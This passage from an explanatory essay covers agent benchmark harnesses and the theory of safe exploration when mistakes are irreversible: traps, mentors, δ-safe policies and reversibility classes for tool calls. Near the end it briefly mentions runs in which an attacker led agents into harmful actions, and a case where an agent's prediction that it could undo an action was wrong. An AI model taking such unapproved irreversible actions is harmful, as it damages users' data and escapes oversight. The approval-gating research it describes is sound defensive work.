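Memory is only part of the explanation, though. OpenAI found that the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's score on harder games. Sol's 38.3% can't be fairly compared with Opus 5's 30.2%, which came from the hidden games, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported the two side by side.

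Whether the higher score counts depends on what it is used for. François Chollet, who created the ARC series, accepts general-purpose settings open to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. The foundation had seen one such harness, from Duke University, raise Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but leave it at 0% on another. For comparing models, 62.7% is the right figure, as The Next Web argues, because Sol's 7.8% came from the same harness. Anyone about to deploy an agent needs a test of the complete system, including its memory, because a change to the harness can matter as much as a new model.

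### How much exploration the games require

A high score doesn't necessarily show skilful exploration. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) claims that simple strategies can complete all 25 public games, in which case that set couldn't distinguish intelligent exploration from crude rules. In a 2025 preview with three hidden games, the winning program scored 12.58% by learning which actions would change the picture and trying those. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that a method that systematically tracked visited states did much better than the leading language models of the time. The foundation's hidden games and its penalty for extra actions reduce the scores of such searches, but only the foundation can check how well these measures work.

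Low scores can also have causes other than poor exploration. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids. In these text versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal at 24 and 23. Five imitations of games from the easier public set are a small sample, but the result suggests that reading and remembering large grids accounted for part of the models' difficulty in March.

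### The price of a failed experiment

In ARC-AGI-3, the only penalty for a bad experiment is the actions it uses. Many games have an undo key, human testers could restart a level at any time, and the game doesn't advance until the player acts. If an agent would otherwise have matched a human baseline of 30 actions, one wasted action lowers its score for that level from 100% to about 94%.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that counting actions also accounts for risk, because an agent that takes fewer actions is less exposed to hazards. That holds when all actions are about equally dangerous. But the count weights a harmless test the same as one that would wreck a robot, so an agent can score 100% without having to tell them apart.

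The best choice in the opening example reverses if a failed trial does permanent damage. Suppose that when the untried action doesn't pay 3, it also stops the other action from paying. Trying it is then worth 7.5 on average over ten steps instead of 14.25, so the agent should take the sure 10. Having more steps left no longer favours the trial either, because a failure would lose the reward from all of them.

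## How can an agent learn when some mistakes cannot be undone?

An agent that knows how likely each outcome is can work out whether trying an action is worth the risk of permanent damage. In an unknown environment it usually has to learn these probabilities first, and algorithms such as R-max do that by trying every action that might lead to high reward. R-max's guarantee holds even in environments with traps, but only because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. A mail robot that has wrecked itself by falling down the stairs gets no reward, but no policy could get more from that state, so the robot still counts as performing optimally.

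Other guarantees rule out traps by assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual assumptions, which are that either someone resets the agent from time to time or the agent can get from any state to any other, which many papers call *ergodicity*. Under either assumption, each mistake causes a limited loss, and the average regret per step can shrink towards zero as the agent learns.

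### Two identical doors

Suppose a robot stands in front of two identical doors. One leads to a room where it will earn 1 per step forever, and the other to a trap where it will earn 0 forever. The robot picks the left door with some probability p. It sees the same thing whichever door hides the trap, so p is the same in both cases. Over T steps, the robot loses (1 − p)T on average if the left door is the good one, and pT if the right door is. These losses add up to T, so in at least one of the cases the robot loses T/2 or more on average.

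More computing power doesn't help, because the robot has no information to work from. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In the previous section's two-action example, the initial trial took only one step, so the agent could learn by trying. Here the agent needs either prior knowledge or someone to ask.

### Why trying everything is fatal

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even a much weaker goal than low regret is dangerous. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, its value eventually approaches the best value available from its current position. An agent can make any number of early mistakes, or fall into a trap, and still meet this standard.

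They proved that for any event, including the agent's own destruction, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent loses the ability to cause it. The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The result holds without this assumption for the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

The proof shows that such an agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the robot has driven at the edge of the stairs nine times and survived. Its records are consistent with a world in which the tenth attempt brings maximal reward forever. A program could simulate that world, so the robot has to do well there too, which requires a tenth attempt. The same argument then applies to an eleventh. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below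 0.7%, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and because he never tried, he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

The theorem gives no time scale, so the destruction may come after ten steps or a trillion. The alternative, being "incapacitated", can also be mild. A locked gate in front of the stairs satisfies the theorem because the robot can no longer fall, but the robot can still deliver mail. Cohen and colleagues admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it became unable to destroy itself.

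The theorem covers only agents that must eventually do well in every computable world. It does not cover AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments by their probability and picks the action with the highest average reward, and AIXI may stop exploring. In a simplified example with a discount factor of 0.9, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, then under its prior the chance that the action will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Trying again would lose about 0.5 and have a 1 in 103 chance of gaining at most 5, which is about 0.05 on average, so the agent gives up. It may be wrong to give up, but an agent that refuses to run that risk has to keep exploring and accept the risk of a mistake it cannot undo.

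### Exploring with a way back

An agent can also limit its exploration to states from which it can probably return. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines a policy as δ-safe if the agent, recalled at a random moment, has a probability of at least δ of getting back to its home state. This probability is an average over all the environments the agent considers possible.

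The agent doesn't know which of these environments it is in, so it needs a single return plan that works in all of them. Suppose the robot can drop into a courtyard with two exits, one of which ends in a pit, and it doesn't know which. A way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of finding it.

Planning with an average of the possible environments doesn't work either. Suppose a door on the way back is either always open or always locked, with even odds. In the average model, the door opens on half of all attempts, so the robot will get through if it keeps trying. In reality, it has a 50% chance of never getting back.

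Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Their algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty for the uncertainty about each move. The stricter condition guarantees that a policy is δ-safe, but it also rules out some δ-safe policies.

The algorithm was tested in a simulation of a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could not get back out of a crater. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured by the fall in the entropy of its height map.

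| Required chance of return | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| None | 3,214 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it explored less than it did under even the strictest requirement. Requiring a 98% chance of return in the average model worked as badly as having no requirement.

However, the 98% doesn't limit the risk of the whole expedition. The algorithm replans after every step, using the rover's current position as its new home, and each plan can carry up to another 2% risk.

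### Expanding a safe region

Later methods start from behaviour known to be safe and gradually extend it. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) does this for environments with finitely many states and no randomness. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that gives an estimate and an error margin for each untested point, based on its similarity to tested ones.

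Suppose the mail robot must learn how fast it can drive and still stop within 1.5 metres. It knows that it stops within 0.5 metres from 1 metre per second, and it assumes that each extra metre per second adds at most 2 metres to the stopping distance. It can then safely test 1.5 metres per second, because it will stop within 1.5 metres. In the test it stops in 1.13 metres, so it can safely test about 1.69 metres per second next. Further tests bring it ever closer to its true limit of 1.73 metres per second without passing it. But if the tyres suddenly lose their grip at 1.4 metres per second, the assumption is false and the first test may wreck the robot.

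*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to whole policies. Its agent considers every model that fits its data and accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays within a limit even under the worst of these models. Among the acceptable policies, it picks the one that leads through the situations it is most uncertain about. Uncertainty therefore makes a policy harder to accept but more likely to be chosen once accepted. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring for its own sake and maximises reward.

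As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs stays within the cost limit. The proof assumes that:

- the agent starts with at least one safe policy;
- costs and dynamics change smoothly, at a limited rate;
- the random noise follows a normal distribution;
- the true dynamics belong to a family of functions that a Gaussian process can model with reliable error margins.

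The limit applies to the average harm per episode. If a fall counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01, each episode may carry a 1% risk of a fall, which gives a 63% chance of at least one fall over 100 episodes. The agent also approaches only the best policy it can reach by safe steps, and may miss a better one that lies beyond a region it can't show to be safe.

In simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with Gaussian processes as models, ActSafe did nothing unsafe while learning. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty did behave unsafely, though it earned more reward in the end. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks instead, to which the proof doesn't apply. There, ActSafe sometimes broke the safety limits, but far less often than earlier methods did. It also needed a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, so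 a robot near real stairs would need a safe place to collect the same data.

### A pessimist with a mentor

The agent can leave exploration to a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that acts on its behalf when asked. Cohen, Catt and Hutter proposed an agent of this kind, Mentee, which hands over control more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit it earns at least as much as the mentor and stops asking. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, added protection against disasters that nobody has thought to describe. At each step, their agent does the following:

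1. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value among these models.
3. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
4. If this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0, it lets the mentor act. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

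This agent, too, eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. It can do better than the mentor if, for example, the mentor chooses at random between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. The agent then comes to choose the better action more than half the time.

The safety result concerns *unprecedented events*, which have never happened in the agent's history, such as driving towards the stairs with wet brakes. For any such event, the agent's models include a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin, and causing the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore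 does something else or asks the mentor.

The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of its twin divided by w. If w is 1% and c is 1 in 1,000, keeping this risk below 5% takes a β of 99.99995%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start would raise the probability of the true model and make the requirement less extreme.

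Nobody has to define a disaster for the agent, so it can't tell disasters from harmless novelties. If the mail robot has never delivered a parcel to the fourth floor, the same bound applies to its first such delivery, and the robot will probably wait for the mentor to make it. Once the mentor has caused an event, the theorem no longer protects against it, because the event has a precedent. Like the guard that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed, the agent needs the truth to be among its models, and its calculation is intractable, as Cohen and Hutter acknowledge.

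### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the set of world models with a measure of similarity between situations. They also change the agent's objective to maximising its chance of surviving the whole run, which is the product of each action's probability of avoiding catastrophe. An agent with a 0.999 probability of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

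An average error that approaches zero therefore does not ensure survival. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, and each has a 1% chance of being fatal. Its error rate is only 0.1%, but its chance of survival is about 1 in 23,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the agent's chance of surviving the whole run to approach the mentor's as the run gets longer, and the share of steps on which it asks for help to approach zero.

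The main assumption, *local generalization*, is that an action the mentor chose in one situation would be nearly as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would choose there. The difference in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the situations.

An agent that can ask a mentor for help may still be unlikely to survive if it rarely asks. Suppose situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the agent can't infer anything about the other sections from knowing which one it is. The wrong action carries a small risk, highest in the middle of the section, and with L = 1 the risk averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. If it guesses wrong in half of the others, its chance of survival is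 about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor never fails. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if any agent's rate of asking goes to zero as runs get longer, its chance of survival also goes to zero in the worst case, even with a perfect mentor.

The solution is to assume that the mentor follows a fairly simple rule from a class the agent knows. One measure of the class's simplicity is its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a rule giving each possible combination of answers. If each rule has the form "take the stairs when the floor's grip is above some threshold", the dimension is 1, because no such rule takes the stairs at the lower of two grip levels but not at the higher. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated on a few points. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly,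 the proof requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure based on how many mistakes such an adversary could force.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate rule, lowers the weights of rules that disagree with the mentor, and uses the weights to propose an action. It asks for help occasionally at random, and whenever the current situation is too far from every recorded situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be.

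Both regret and the rate of asking then go to zero, but possibly very slowly. If n numbers describe a situation, the proven upper bound on the share of steps where the agent asks for help shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(4n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring the other factors in the bound, that is 10% after a million steps for n = 1 and 72% for n = 10. With n = 10, reaching 10% would take 10⁴² steps. The agent may need far less help in practice, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

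The 2025 sequel adds ordinary rewards and lets actions affect later states, so the agent must do useful work as well as survive. It proves that the average regret and the rate of asking for help both go to zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets. Earlier results of this kind, including one by Kosoy from 2019, assumed a finite number of states, so an agent could eventually ask about every one.

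### What the mentor has to do

These theorems define regret relative to the mentor's performance, so an agent that survives 1,000 steps 37% of the time has no regret if its mentor does no better. People can also give wrong answers, as Waymo's remote agent did about the school bus.

Cohen and Hutter point out that some dangerous sequences of actions are so complicated that a human mentor would neither stumble on them nor recognise the danger if an agent proposed them. It is therefore safer for an agent to ask a mentor "what would you do here?" than "may I do this?", although many approval systems for AI agents use the second question.

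The mentor must also answer in time. The theorems assume that the answer arrives before the agent has to act. A mail robot that drives at 2 metres per second and waits five seconds for an answer covers 10 metres, so it has to ask while it can still stop, or wait somewhere safe. The theorems also limit the total number of questions over a whole run, but not how many arrive at once. In the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars all needed help at the same time, and a backlog formed.

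The measure of similarity is harder to check. The proofs work with any set of features for which local generalization holds, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply the distances. But if wax doesn't show up on camera, the distance between a waxed floor and a dry one is zero. Local generalization then fails for every value of L, and the robot brakes too late without having asked for help. A robot that makes the opposite error, such as treating every new wall colour as unfamiliar, will only ask many useless questions.

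### Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Designers can often label a software agent's actions in advance by how reversible they are. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four kinds: those that change nothing, such as reading a file; those the agent can reverse exactly; those it can only compensate for, such as sending an email that later needs a correction; and those it can't repair at all. They study users who change their minds while an agent is working. Once the agent has taken an irreversible step that conflicts with the new instructions, no planner can fully satisfy those instructions. This follows directly from the definitions, but it supports the useful rule of leaving irreversible steps until last.

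Suppose a travel task has ten steps. In 30% of such tasks, a contradiction appears, and it is equally likely to be in the result of any step. An agent that cancels the old flight in step three finds the contradiction too late in 24% of tasks, compared with 3% if it cancels in step ten. Waiting can also cause problems, for example if the deadline for a refund passes.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read data to R4 for calls that reveal something to outsiders. Calls that the classifier doesn't recognise also count as R4. By default, the agent asks for approval before any call in R2 or above, which includes actions it can compensate for but not undo. The class comes from a register of 536 tools, so it doesn't depend on the agent's prediction of whether an undo will work, which was wrong in the Replit case.

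The labels are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and agreed with 75. He chose a higher class for 67 and a lower one for 6, often because he made different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it.

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs. In all 29 runs where an attacker had succeeded and the harmful action was identifiable, the rules would have required approval for that action. Asking before every write would have caught 18 of them. The other 11 were caught only because the rules treat retrieving a web page as a possible leak. In the 1,209 harmless runs, both approaches would have produced about 1.6 approval requests per run, so the finer classes didn't reduce interruptions. Old recordings can't be used to determine whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

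Tests with real files and databases showed that an action can become irreversible after the agent has taken it. Restoring a saved copy of a file undoes the agent's edit, but it also erases anything a colleague has added since. Deleting a table the agent created can destroy a row someone else has just entered, even though the database then looks exactly as it did before. An agent that relies on undoing its actions therefore has to check first whether anyone else has changed the same data since.
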